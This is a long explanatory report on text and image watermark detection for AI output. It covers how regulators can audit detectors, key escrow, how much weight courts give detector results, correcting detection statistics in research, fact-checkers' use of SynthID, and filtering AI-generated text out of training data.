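| It answers selectively | Only the person asking knows | Approved users can compare refusals | Anyone can document refusals | Signed, time-stamped results; a log of requests |
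| It changes the threshold | Outsiders are unlikely to notice | Approved users can retest old samples | Anyone can retest old samples | Documented settings; a published hash |
| It retires the detector | Outsiders may never find out | Approved users lose access | A query service stops; released software still works | A compatible replacement |
| It goes out of business | Nobody can check old content | Nobody can check old content | Only people with released software or a public key can check | Key escrow |

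A weakness of vetted access is that Anthropic would know that a query came from the AI Office, and could use a lower threshold for that account than for a newspaper's. The regulator can guard against this by asking a newspaper, a university and a laboratory to submit the same texts. If the detector treats everyone equally, they should all get the same answers.

An independent laboratory could go further and run a copy of the detector on its own computers. The developer would not see the samples, and the laboratory could examine full scores without showing them to the public. It would have to send some of the same texts to the live service to confirm that both give the same results. The main risk is that someone leaks the copy.

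Documentation can reveal things that no test of the detector can, such as whether a company gives each customer a different key. To investigate this, the AI Office already has the legal power to appoint outside auditors, inspect a company's premises in the EU and order the company to keep relevant data. It can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. If a company ignores a formal order, the European Parliament and Council allow daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

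A developer can also commit to its settings in advance, as it does to its key under PVMark. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday suggest publishing a hash of the watermark's parameters. If the hashed file also contained the threshold, an auditor who later saw the file could confirm that the developer hadn't changed the threshold in it since publishing the hash. The auditor would still need to test whether the live service uses those settings.

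### Key escrow

*VOW* points out that a duty to make content detectable is in practice a duty to keep answering queries, which a bankrupt company can't do. The Code's handover to the authorities may come too late, because by then the engineers may have left and the servers may have been shut down.

Under key escrow, the company deposits what the detector needs with a trusted outside body while it is still in business. The deposit has to include the key, the detector software, the rules for splitting text into tokens, the threshold and a set of texts with known results. The holder can check the deposit by running the detector on new output from the live model. If long passages from the model don't test positive, the company has probably deposited the wrong key.

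The company would have to update the deposit whenever it changed its watermark, and keep the old keys in it so that people could still check older text. The agreement should state when the holder may use the deposit, for example after a bankruptcy, a long service interruption or a court order.

Anyone who holds the key could also forge the watermark, so the company could split the key among five institutions so that any three can reconstruct it. A thief would have to break into three of them to get the key, and if two lost their parts, the remaining three could still reconstruct it.

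### Using a detection result as evidence

Suppose the newsroom reports that Claude processed the chemical company's statement, and the company sues. The signed result doesn't prove that Anthropic's detector was right, and the company can't run the test itself. ArentFox Schiff leaves open how much weight a court should give such a result.

Asking Anthropic to repeat the test would add little. A court would learn more from a zero-knowledge proof, or from a laboratory or escrow holder that could rerun the calculation and report the full score. The court would also need the detector's error rates and a rough estimate, made without the detector's result, of how likely the company was to have used Claude.

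Even a correct result may not settle the dispute. Edwards compares a watermark to the record of a car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving when an accident happened. The watermark doesn't show who wrote the prompts or what they intended. She expects lawyers to cast doubt on watermarks by citing tools that remove them, and to interpret a missing watermark in their client's favor. Junior judges would have to weigh these arguments without forensic training or money for experts.

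Someone may also need to show that a text did not come from Claude, but an ordinary negative result is weak evidence of this. *Watermarking* describes using separate error levels for wrongly attributing a text to a watermark and for wrongly ruling the watermark out.

In the worked example, only about 1% of marked 400-token passages score below 413, compared with about three-quarters of unmarked ones. A detector could therefore report the watermark as absent for scores below 413, present for scores above 465 and uncertain in between. But the lower limit works only for unedited text, because editing can push a marked passage's score below it.

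A student wrongly accused by a university has fewer options than a company with lawyers. The student should ask for the signed result and check that its hash matches the submitted essay. Even one extra space changes the hash, so a mismatch may be innocent, but the university should be able to explain it. The student should also ask for the detector's false positive rate on texts of that length.

Earlier drafts may help a student more. If a long draft tests negative and the final version tests positive, Claude may only have proofread the essay. ArentFox Schiff advises people who write with AI to record where and how they used it. Someone who never used AI can still keep dated drafts. An approved researcher or civil society group could run Anthropic's detector on the drafts for the student.

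The student can also complain to a regulator. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* calls individual complaints essential to enforcement, and the AI Office can use its powers in response to a complaint before it opens a formal investigation. A complaint might lead Anthropic to correct a faulty detector, but it would not overturn the university's decision, which the student would have to appeal separately.

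### Enforcement up to December 2026

Authorities can require a company to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. No enforcement case under Article 50(2) seems to have become public by early December 2026.

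Regulators have had little time to bring a case. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots and image generators people used over the summer were on the market before August, so their developers had until 2 December to comply. National authorities also started slowly. Governments had to name their contact points by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026.

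The AI Office may prefer to negotiate. A Commission official said it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers of general-purpose models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. If a company under investigation offers to fix a problem, the AI Office can make the offer binding and close the case. But the Commission has been willing to open formal investigations into generative AI, and did so under another EU digital law in January 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

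The Code also provides for a task force of signatories and other interested parties, which the AI Office would consult before endorsing common benchmarks. Without those benchmarks, a developer can dispute almost any pass mark a regulator chooses. A developer would find it much harder to defend a product whose long outputs had no watermark at all, so such cases may be the easiest to bring first.

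## Using detection in research and fact-checking

Researchers who want to know how much of a collection is AI-made can also use the error rates that a regulator measures. Suppose Anthropic's detector flags 1,200 of 10,000 news articles, or 12%, as carrying Claude's watermark. To estimate how many actually carry it, a media researcher has to correct that figure for the detector's errors.

### Correcting the flagged share

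The flagged articles include marked ones that the detector caught and unmarked ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

With a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of articles that carry the watermark is 11.9% divided by 59.9%, or about 20%. That is nearly 2,000 articles. The detector caught about 1,192 of them and wrongly flagged about 8 others.

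The estimate changes a lot if the detection rate is wrong. If the true rate were 40%, the same 1,200 flags would mean that 30% of the articles carried the watermark. The false positive rate matters less here, since raising it to 1% would lower the estimate only to 19%. It matters more when watermarks are rare. If the detector had flagged only 1.5% of the articles, the same increase would cut the estimate from 2.3% to 0.8%.

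Collecting more articles doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 articles, the sampling error is only about 1 percentage point either way. But if the 60% detection rate came from a test on 300 texts, the actual rate could easily be 54% or 66%, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 22%.

The error rates also have to be measured on texts similar to the ones being checked. OpenAI's watermark detector caught 92% of unedited psychology passages but only 17% after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words. Suppose it flagged 12% of a collection, with a false positive rate of 1%. A researcher who assumed that nobody had edited the texts would estimate that 12% carried the watermark. If the writers had all edited their texts as heavily as in OpenAI's test, the true share would be 69%.

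A researcher with access to the detector can measure the false positive rate by running it on articles published before the watermark existed. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on how much journalists rewrite AI drafts before publication. The researcher can generate watermarked articles for testing, but neither the researcher nor the developer knows how much rewriting to simulate. A newspaper that shared its AI drafts alongside the published versions would help more than another laboratory test.

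### Why one detector isn't enough

Even a perfect estimate of Claude's share would leave out most AI text. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports that 50% of consumers surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 used ChatGPT, about 40% used Gemini and about 10% used Claude. The survey counted users, not published text. But if AI wrote 20% of news articles and Claude wrote a tenth of those, a researcher relying on Anthropic's detector would estimate that AI wrote only 2% of news articles.

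The researcher could apply each developer's detector, correct each result and add up the estimates. An article drafted with Claude and expanded with ChatGPT might then count twice. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only in the EU, so the total for American newspapers would miss most text from ChatGPT.

Open models make the counting even harder. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that each run the same open model and watermark its output with their own key. Anyone checking whether a text came from that model would have to query a hundred services.

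### How much of the web is AI-made

Researchers who want to estimate the total amount of AI-generated text from all models use classifiers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with fewer than 5 points a year in the two years before. It was 33% for pages only in English, 17% for pages with no English, and about 6% for pages on .gov and .edu sites.

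They ran a freely downloadable version of the Pangram classifier on every page. On pages with English text they also ran Binoculars, which judges a text by how predictable its words are to a pair of language models. They then applied a more elaborate version of the correction above, using separate error rates for different kinds of page.

Researchers measured false positives by running classifiers, including Pangram, on web pages archived before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. They had set Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human writing in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Someone who trusted the 1% figure and assumed that Pangram detects 72.5% of AI text would have wrongly concluded that 38% of the mixed-language pages contained AI text.

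Those flags seem to have been mistakes. Pangram's commercial model checked 20,100 of the old pages and flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered the classifier.

The detection rate was less certain. In English test collections, the free Pangram model detected 66% to 100% of texts that involved AI. In other languages it detected 36%, but the AI texts in that test came from models from around 2023. Visokay and colleagues had to leave out one collection because Pangram had trained on similar texts. Including it would have raised the assumed detection rate for fully AI-written English from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimate of AI text by about a fifth.

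Access to watermark detectors would have changed the result very little, because Claude's text watermark was only days old in August 2026 and OpenAI had not announced one. Google could have provided a separate count for Gemini.

In a few years, though, watermarks could make this kind of study much more accurate. If a watermark detector with a very low false positive rate flags 5,000 web pages, those pages almost certainly contain AI text. A researcher can then run the classifier on them to measure how much AI text it catches on the web, in each language and from current models. The result would probably be somewhat too high, because pages whose watermark survived have been edited less than most pages with AI text.

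Such a study would need a fast detector. The free Pangram model processed about 30 texts a second, so it could process the 5.1 million pages in about two days. A developer's query service that handled one text a second would take two months.

### Counts of new articles

One of the narrower studies that Visokay and colleagues summarise, by Russell and colleagues, also used Pangram. It examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers. Watermark detectors could not have replaced Pangram, since Gemini was then the only major chatbot known to watermark its text.

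Graphite, a marketing firm, found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles rose sharply at first, then stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over much of that period, but they counted everything in the archive, including old pages. The AI share of the whole web can keep rising while the share among new articles stays flat, because new articles are added to a web written mostly by people. That doesn't explain why the growth sped up, so the studies may also differ because they cover different kinds of page.

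The Pew Research Center reported the share of English-language pages that one classifier flagged, without correcting for the classifier's errors. That share can show whether AI text is becoming more common if the error rates stay the same, but it's a poor guide to how much AI text there is in total.

### From a collection to a single text

The correction works because errors average out over thousands of texts, so it can't be used to identify which flagged texts are AI-made. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after giving the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial classifier flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. The prize had not reached a decision when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case.

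A positive result from a watermark detector would have given the judges separate evidence that AI had processed the story, though a negative result would have done little to clear the author.

### Checking an image before a deadline

Fact-checkers have had more success with images, because they can use the public tools immediately. On 3 January 2026, a picture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro being led to a transport plane spread across social media. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from a network of European broadcasters that verifies online material, describes how members used SynthID to show that the picture was AI-generated. They did so hours before the White House released a real photograph of Maduro in custody.

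The fact-checkers used visual errors in the picture as evidence alongside the watermark. The plane had impossible landing gear, the badges on the guards' uniforms matched no known unit, and the shadows on the faces were inconsistent. These clues would have been useful even if the picture had come from a model that doesn't watermark its images.

The newsletter advises people who get an inconclusive result to look for a cleaner copy of the image, because heavy filters or photographing the image on a screen can hide the watermark.

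Gemini also reads Content Credentials, so fact-checkers can look for both marks in one place. But a picture from social media may have lost its credentials.

The tools differ in which files they accept, which matters near a deadline. EBU Spotlight (2026) compared detectors released by the summer of 2026 and noted that OpenAI's page accepted images and audio but not video, so journalists uploaded screenshots from videos instead. Meta's checker took videos of up to 50 MB and TikTok's up to 100 MB, so a newsroom might have to compress a high-quality recording first, which can weaken the watermark. Nvidia was testing a video classifier that needs no watermark and scores each frame, but the broadcasters who tried the demonstration version had mixed results.

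In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS ran 243 tests on tools from thirteen companies. Seven of the companies seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

### When a tool contradicts itself

A detector can also return different results for the same file. On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept (2026) uploaded the White House version to Gemini, asked about SynthID, and published the result, which was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture.

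Google then said that it couldn't reproduce the result. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) reports that when its journalists tried again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the picture authentic and described the crying woman as stoic. The third time, Gemini said that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI. Google had no explanation.

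There is good evidence that somebody altered the picture. Levy Armstrong hadn't cried, according to her lawyer, who was at the arrest, and Fortune (2026) also reported that Noem's account had posted the original first. It is still unknown whether Google's AI altered it. Gemini's first answer may have been a false positive, or Gemini may have missed a real watermark in its third. An editor could safely have published that the White House had posted an altered photograph, but not that Google's software had altered it.

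In July, fact-checkers at Lead Stories found a fault in the same tool, and anyone could reproduce it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, uploaded a real photograph, a real video, an AI image and an AI video in different orders in four chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. An AI video therefore passed as unmarked if a real photograph came before it. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

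This fault doesn't fully explain the January case, because Gemini's first answer there distinguished between files that the journalists had uploaded together. But both cases show that a chatbot placed between the user and the detector may not run the detector, or may attach its result to the wrong file. Dedicated detection sites, such as OpenAI's page and the site that Google opened to everyone in October, avoid this risk.

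People who still use Gemini should start a new chat for each file, as Schenk recommended before the fix. They should also save the file, the exact question and the answer. Google repeatedly asked The Intercept for its first question, which it hadn't kept. The signed results that the EU Code provides for would also help, because they would show whether the detector's result had changed or the chatbot had misreported it.

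### The terms of access for text

The editor with the suspicious press release has no such public tool and must apply to each developer. It makes sense to apply well before there is a story to check, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises an answer by a set time.

| | OpenAI's text detector | Anthropic's text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers and expert organisations | Groups on the EU Code's list, and selected businesses |
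| Applicants outside the EU | No regional limit announced | Not excluded, but the civil society groups it lists are from the EU |
| Query limits | None announced | None announced |
| Right to publish findings | Not addressed in the announcement | Not addressed on the help page |
| Refusals | Decided case by case | No appeal route on the help page |

The Code's promise of unlimited checks for verified experts fills one of these gaps. But the developer verifies the experts and judges whether their need is legitimate, so it could still turn down a critic. A refused applicant in Berlin could complain to the AI Office, but one in São Paulo might find it harder to get a European regulator to act, even though Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide.

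Researchers need the right to publish their findings as much as they need access to the detector. If the terms require a developer's approval before publication, the developer could block a finding that its detector often flags second-language writers' work as AI-generated. Even without such a rule, a researcher who needs the detector for a three-year project may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company, since it can withdraw access.

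### Who should choose the examiners

Vetting is meant to keep the detector away from people who would use it to perfect a forgery or accuse somebody unfairly. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a professor or hiring manager won't have read Anthropic's warnings before acting on a result. A developer can require approved users to read them. Vetting also makes high usage limits safer, since a company can allow a known university millions of checks that it couldn't allow an anonymous account.

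The argument against this arrangement is that the developer chooses who examines its work, so it can shape the published evidence without interfering with anyone's results. For example, it could approve researchers who want to count watermarks in newspapers and turn down those who want to test how often the detector fails on edited text. Readers would then get too favourable a picture of the detector, even if every published study were honest.

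There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, and their text detectors have been open to outsiders for only a short time. But so far, independent testers have found faults mostly in tools they could use without the developer's approval. Lead Stories needed only a Gemini account, and Reuters found the problem with cropped images on Meta's public page. Desyatirikov had to study Claude's text watermark without the detector, and the result was inconclusive.

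Developers could leave the vetting of applicants to an outside body. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, researchers who want internal data from the largest online platforms apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. A similar body could approve applicants for watermark detectors, give written reasons for refusals, and guarantee the right to publish after the developer has had a few weeks to fix any security flaw. The developer could still suspend an account that seemed to be probing the watermark on behalf of a forger, but would have to show the body its evidence.

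## Filtering AI output out of training data

Curators, who choose and clean the text that models learn from, often want to know which web pages came from another model. Google researchers were working on this problem in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Even a fair vetting body would do little for curators, because they may need to check a billion pages instead of 10,000 news articles.

### Google's translation watermark

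Around 2011, translation software learned from pairs of web pages that gave the same text in two languages, but many of the translations had come from software. For *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues searched the pages' source code for translation plug-ins. Among pages paired with English, plug-ins accounted for 50.6% of the Tagalog material, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. A system that learned from these pages could repeat the mistakes of its own earlier versions.

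The team designed a watermark so that Google could recognise its own translations and leave them out of its training data. The software produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence, and a secret formula turned each candidate into a string of ones and zeros. The software favoured candidates with more ones, as long as they were nearly as good as its first choice. To check a web page later, Google would apply the formula to its text and test whether the resulting string had more ones than chance would explain. In the version built to survive editing, the formula worked on runs of three to five words, so changing one word left most of the string intact.

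The detector found more than 80% of the watermarked text in several languages and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the rest. That is too many false positives for a newsroom, but a curator might accept them, because each one only removes a page from the training data and doesn't accuse anybody. Suppose a set of 1,000 Tagalog pages had 506 machine translations, all produced by Google's software, and 494 human ones. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 6%, the filter would remove about 405 of the machine translations and 30 of the human ones, reducing the machine-made share from 51% to 18%.

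Venugopal and colleagues designed the watermark for private detection, so that nobody could detect it without access to the system that produced it. They also wanted it to work across several versions of the software, since old translations stay on the web. Google's *Watermarking of structured results and watermark generation*, a patent based on a March 2011 application, extends the method to search results and summaries. The 2011 paper doesn't say whether Google Translate used the watermark.

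### Reasons to remove AI text, and reasons to keep it

Repeated errors are still a worry. If a chatbot often gives the wrong date for a treaty and people publish its answer on hundreds of pages, a new model's training data will contain the same mistake hundreds of times, apparently from independent sources. Curators may also want to preserve variety, since output from a few popular models can fill the web with similar phrasing.

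Licence terms are another reason to filter out AI output, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on it. A watermark can show that a text came from a particular model, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a detector would help a curator find text covered by these terms. If detection is private, a developer may be able to tell that a finished model was trained on its text, even though the curator had no way to find that text beforehand.

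AI text can also spoil the tests that researchers use to compare models. People post test questions online with a chatbot's answers, and a model that trains on those pages may recall the answers instead of working them out. The test's own reference answers may also come from a chatbot when the test's makers wanted human ones. A query service is enough to check those reference answers, because a test set may contain only 5,000 items.

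Plenty of AI text is harmless or useful. If a reporter in Manila writes an article in Tagalog and Claude translates it, the translation carries Claude's watermark, and a filter could remove the only English version of the reporter's facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that people's edits may make AI text more suitable for training. If so, a watermark that disappears under heavy editing may help curators, because the filter would mostly remove text that nobody had improved.

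Developers also generate training text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examines two common kinds: web pages that a model has rephrased and "textbooks" that a model has written. A curator can't use a watermark to distinguish a good generated textbook from generated spam, so they still need to measure quality.

### What happens when models train on mixed data

Much of the concern about AI text in training data comes from model collapse, a decline in quality over generations when each model trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023 and published the work in *Nature* in 2024.

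Training models on other models' output can reduce variety. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and each new model trains only on 1,000 texts generated by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of those texts contains the fact, in which case neither the new model nor any later model in the chain can learn it. The fact can return if each new model also trains on fresh human text. The web still contains a great deal of human text, so a chain of models trained only on each other's output is a poor guide to the effects of training on a web crawl.

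*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) later tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on training data that was up to 50% synthetic (model-generated). Models trained with modest synthetic shares performed well. Larger models could be trained on about twice the synthetic share of smaller ones before their performance fell by the same amount, though the effect depended strongly on the task. The experiments deliberately left out quality filtering, so a curator who removed poor synthetic text might get better results.

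*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) found that models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data improve in three phases as training grows. The shifts between phases reflect changes in how well a model learns common and rare knowledge. A curator who tries a mixture on a small model and tests that model only on common facts could therefore miss a problem with rare ones.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (September 2026), a theoretical paper, is more pessimistic about mixing but offers a way around the problem. It studies a simple model that learns to predict numbers from examples, some of which a biased "teacher" has labelled. Suppose the right answer is always 2 times the input, but the teacher, which labelled a tenth of the examples, multiplies by 2.5. A model that fits all the examples together will settle on 2.05 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.5),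 and more data from the same mixture won't bring it closer to 2. This lasting error, which even a small share of synthetic data can cause, is called "strong model collapse".

The paper proves that training on real and synthetic data in two separate stages, instead of on the mixture, avoids this. Language models are far more complicated than the model in the proof, so the result may not carry over. If it does, curators would have a reason to label AI text even when they planned to keep it, because they would need to know which documents are synthetic to separate the stages.

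### How much one detector can remove

Suppose a crawl holds 1 billion documents, 30% of them AI-generated, and one developer's models produced a quarter of those, or 75 million. If the developer's private detector can still read the marks in half of those 75 million, filtering with it removes 37.5 million documents, or 12.5% of the AI text.

Now suppose developers had marked 80% of all AI text and every detector were open. If half of the marks were still readable, a curator could remove 120 million documents, or 40% of the AI text.

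Both filters also remove some of the 700 million human documents. The table assumes that there are 20 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| | One private detector | All 20 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| AI documents removed | 37.5 million | 120 million |
| Share of AI text removed | 12.5% | 40% |
| Human documents wrongly removed | 0.7 million | 13.9 million |
| AI share of what remains (30% before filtering) | 27% | 21% |

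At a false positive rate of 1% per detector, the 20 detectors together would wrongly remove about 127 million human documents, more than the number of AI documents they were meant to find. Open detectors would therefore need strict thresholds, or signposts showing the curator which detector to run on each page.

A developer that runs its own detector can choose the threshold that suits its crawl. Suppose all 75 million of its AI-generated documents were unedited 400-token passages like those in the worked example. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would catch 23 million more of them but remove about 6 million more human documents, which may be worthwhile. Raising it to 10% would catch another 17 million but remove another 63 million human documents.

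The developer can also add up scores across a website. In the worked example, a 400-token passage with a quarter of its tokens changed kept only about 19 of its 60 extra points, and the detector caught about 8% of such passages. Ten such passages from one site would together score about 190 points above the unmarked average of 4,000, while chance typically moves that total by only 63. At the same 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch about three-quarters of such sites, provided it counted repeated menus and slogans only once. Someone who gets only yes-or-no answers can't do this.

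### Why a query service doesn't suit a crawl

A service would need about 32 years to check a billion documents at one per second, or 12 days at 1,000 per second, and the curator would have to repeat this with every developer. Google handles about a million requests a day across all its public checks, so a billion checks would equal nearly three years of that traffic.

If each check cost a tenth of a cent, checking the whole crawl once would cost $1 million with one developer's detector and $20 million with 20 developers' detectors. A curator can't currently budget for this because Anthropic lists neither a price nor a volume limit for its text detector.

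A curator could reduce the number of queries by checking a few pages from each site, or by running a classifier first and sending only the pages it flags. If the classifier flagged a fifth of the crawl, the curator would still have to send 200 million documents to each service.

Sending them would also show a rival what the curator planned to train on. The curator's selection of pages from a public crawl may be secret even though most of the pages are not. Training sets can also include archives licensed from publishers under contracts that may forbid sharing them. The EU Code restricts what signatories may do with submissions, but the curator would have to trust a competitor to comply.

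The competitor may not have to offer the service to commercial curators, because they aren't on the Code's list of experts. Anthropic also doesn't give access to a start-up that wants to remove Claude's text from a crawl, because the start-up isn't checking its own Claude output.

A university might have more success, because it is on the list and verified experts can make unlimited requests. In principle, a university building a language model could ask for a billion free checks. Anthropic could reply that cleaning a training set isn't the kind of legitimate need the Code covers, and the Code is unclear on this point.

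Curators of image collections have more options. They can read signed metadata on their own machines if the crawler has kept the original files. They can also check for the watermark through OpenAI's API, but they have to upload every file they want to check.

### Other ways to filter a crawl

Local software would avoid most of these problems. A watermark detector only has to split the text into tokens and apply a formula, without running a language model. If one processor core handled a million tokens per second, 100 cores could check a billion documents of 800 tokens each in a little over two hours.

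Google's published code can't be used to filter Gemini's output out of training data, because it lacks the key that Gemini uses. OpenAI's planned open-source release of textGrain would have the same limitation unless the company also published a key. The split-key design from Milis and colleagues would provide a key that can be published, but detection with the public half needs about four times as much text as detection with a single key, so it would work better on long articles than on forum comments.

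A publisher that doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles might welcome a forged mark on them, because filters would then drop the articles. Someone who wanted to get propaganda into a training set would try to remove the mark.

Alternatively, a neutral body could hold the developers' keys, run every detector once on each public crawl and publish a list of the flagged pages. Common Crawl, the public web archive, could distribute the list with its data. Curators would not have to send documents to anyone, and a small start-up would get the same labels as Google. The list would in effect be a public yes-or-no detector, but a slow one, because anyone testing an altered text would have to put it online and wait for the next crawl. The body would need strong security to protect so many keys, and it could not check private or licensed collections without receiving copies.

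Classifiers can also detect text without a watermark, including text from open-weight models. A classifier that detected 72.5% of the AI text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the human text would remove 217.5 million AI documents and 31.5 million human ones from the example crawl, leaving it about 11% AI-made. Those rates are in line with the figures that Visokay and colleagues used or measured for the free Pangram model on English pages. All 20 watermark detectors together would leave much more AI text in the crawl, but they would remove less than half as many human documents.

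A classifier may also remove some kinds of human writing more often than others. Pangram's free model, for example, wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the old pages that mixed English with another language, so a curator who relied on it could lose a large part of the writing from bilingual communities. A watermark's false positives are mostly due to chance, so they should be spread fairly evenly across the web.

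The simplest filter is the crawl date. A curator can use only pages that an archive captured before 2022, when the web contained very little chatbot text. The capture date is more reliable than the date on the page, since a website can put any date on an article. The resulting model would lack information about recent events unless the curator added newer text from sources known to be reliable. An early cut-off also doesn't remove all machine-made text. Google's 2011 collection, for example, contained machine-made text in its Tagalog pages.

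| Method | AI text it can find | Documents the curator must share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private detector | The developer's own marked text | None | Only the developer can use it |
| Query service | Marked text from each developer that grants access | Every document checked | Too slow and expensive for a whole crawl |
| Local software | Marked text from developers that publish a key | None | Makes forgery easier |
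| Shared filter | Marked text from all participating developers | None for a public crawl | One body holds many keys |
| Classifier | Any text whose style it recognises | None if it runs locally | Can remove whole groups of human pages |
| Crawl date | Everything after the cut-off, human or AI | None | No recent knowledge |

### Whether private detection gives large developers cleaner data

Liu and colleagues consider data cleaning one of the best uses of a text watermark for developers. The developer benefits directly and does not need to release the detector. The watermark could also record the model's version and the date, so the developer could remove text from an old, unreliable model and keep text from a newer one. They expected no risk of losing customers because users would not notice the watermark, but developers now announce their watermarks, and some Claude users said they had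 cancelled over the announcement.

A private detector gives its owner an advantage over universities and new firms, but in the example the advantage is small. The classifier, which everyone can use, lowers the AI share to about 11%. Suppose the large developer also runs its private detector, and the classifier has already found 72.5% of the documents with readable marks. The private detector then finds only about 10 million more documents, which lowers the AI share to just under 10%.

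The advantage grows with market share. If the developer had produced three-quarters of the AI text instead of a quarter, the same two steps would leave a crawl about 7% AI-generated. A dominant chatbot company could then have noticeably cleaner data than a start-up with the same crawl and classifier.

The percentages may also understate the benefit of a private detector, because it finds the developer's own AI output, and Venugopal and colleagues worried most about a system learning from its own mistakes. Start-ups face less of this risk because their models have produced little of the text on the web. But universities and new firms often train smaller models, which tolerated less synthetic data in the 2025 experiments, so the same amount of leftover AI text could harm their models more.

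Even if detectors were made public, a developer that keeps copies of its outputs would still have an advantage, because it could search them for matches with a crawl, subject to its privacy promises. It could do this alone, whereas a shared record of everyone's outputs would, as Zhao and colleagues note, require companies to coordinate.

None of these works measures how much filtering with a private detector improves the resulting model. Liu and colleagues make an argument about incentives, and the studies of mixed data vary the synthetic share without comparing companies that can filter their own output with companies that can't. The 2011 experiment measured how well Google could recognise its own translations, but didn't retrain the translation system on the filtered pages.

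Researchers could test the claim with the public SynthID-Text code. They could give each of five open models a different key, mix the models' output with human text, and filter one copy of the mixture with a single key and another with all five. They could then train the same small model on each filtered copy and on an unfiltered one, and compare the results. They would have to test several levels of editing to the AI text, because a private detector is much less useful if people rewrite most AI text before they publish it.
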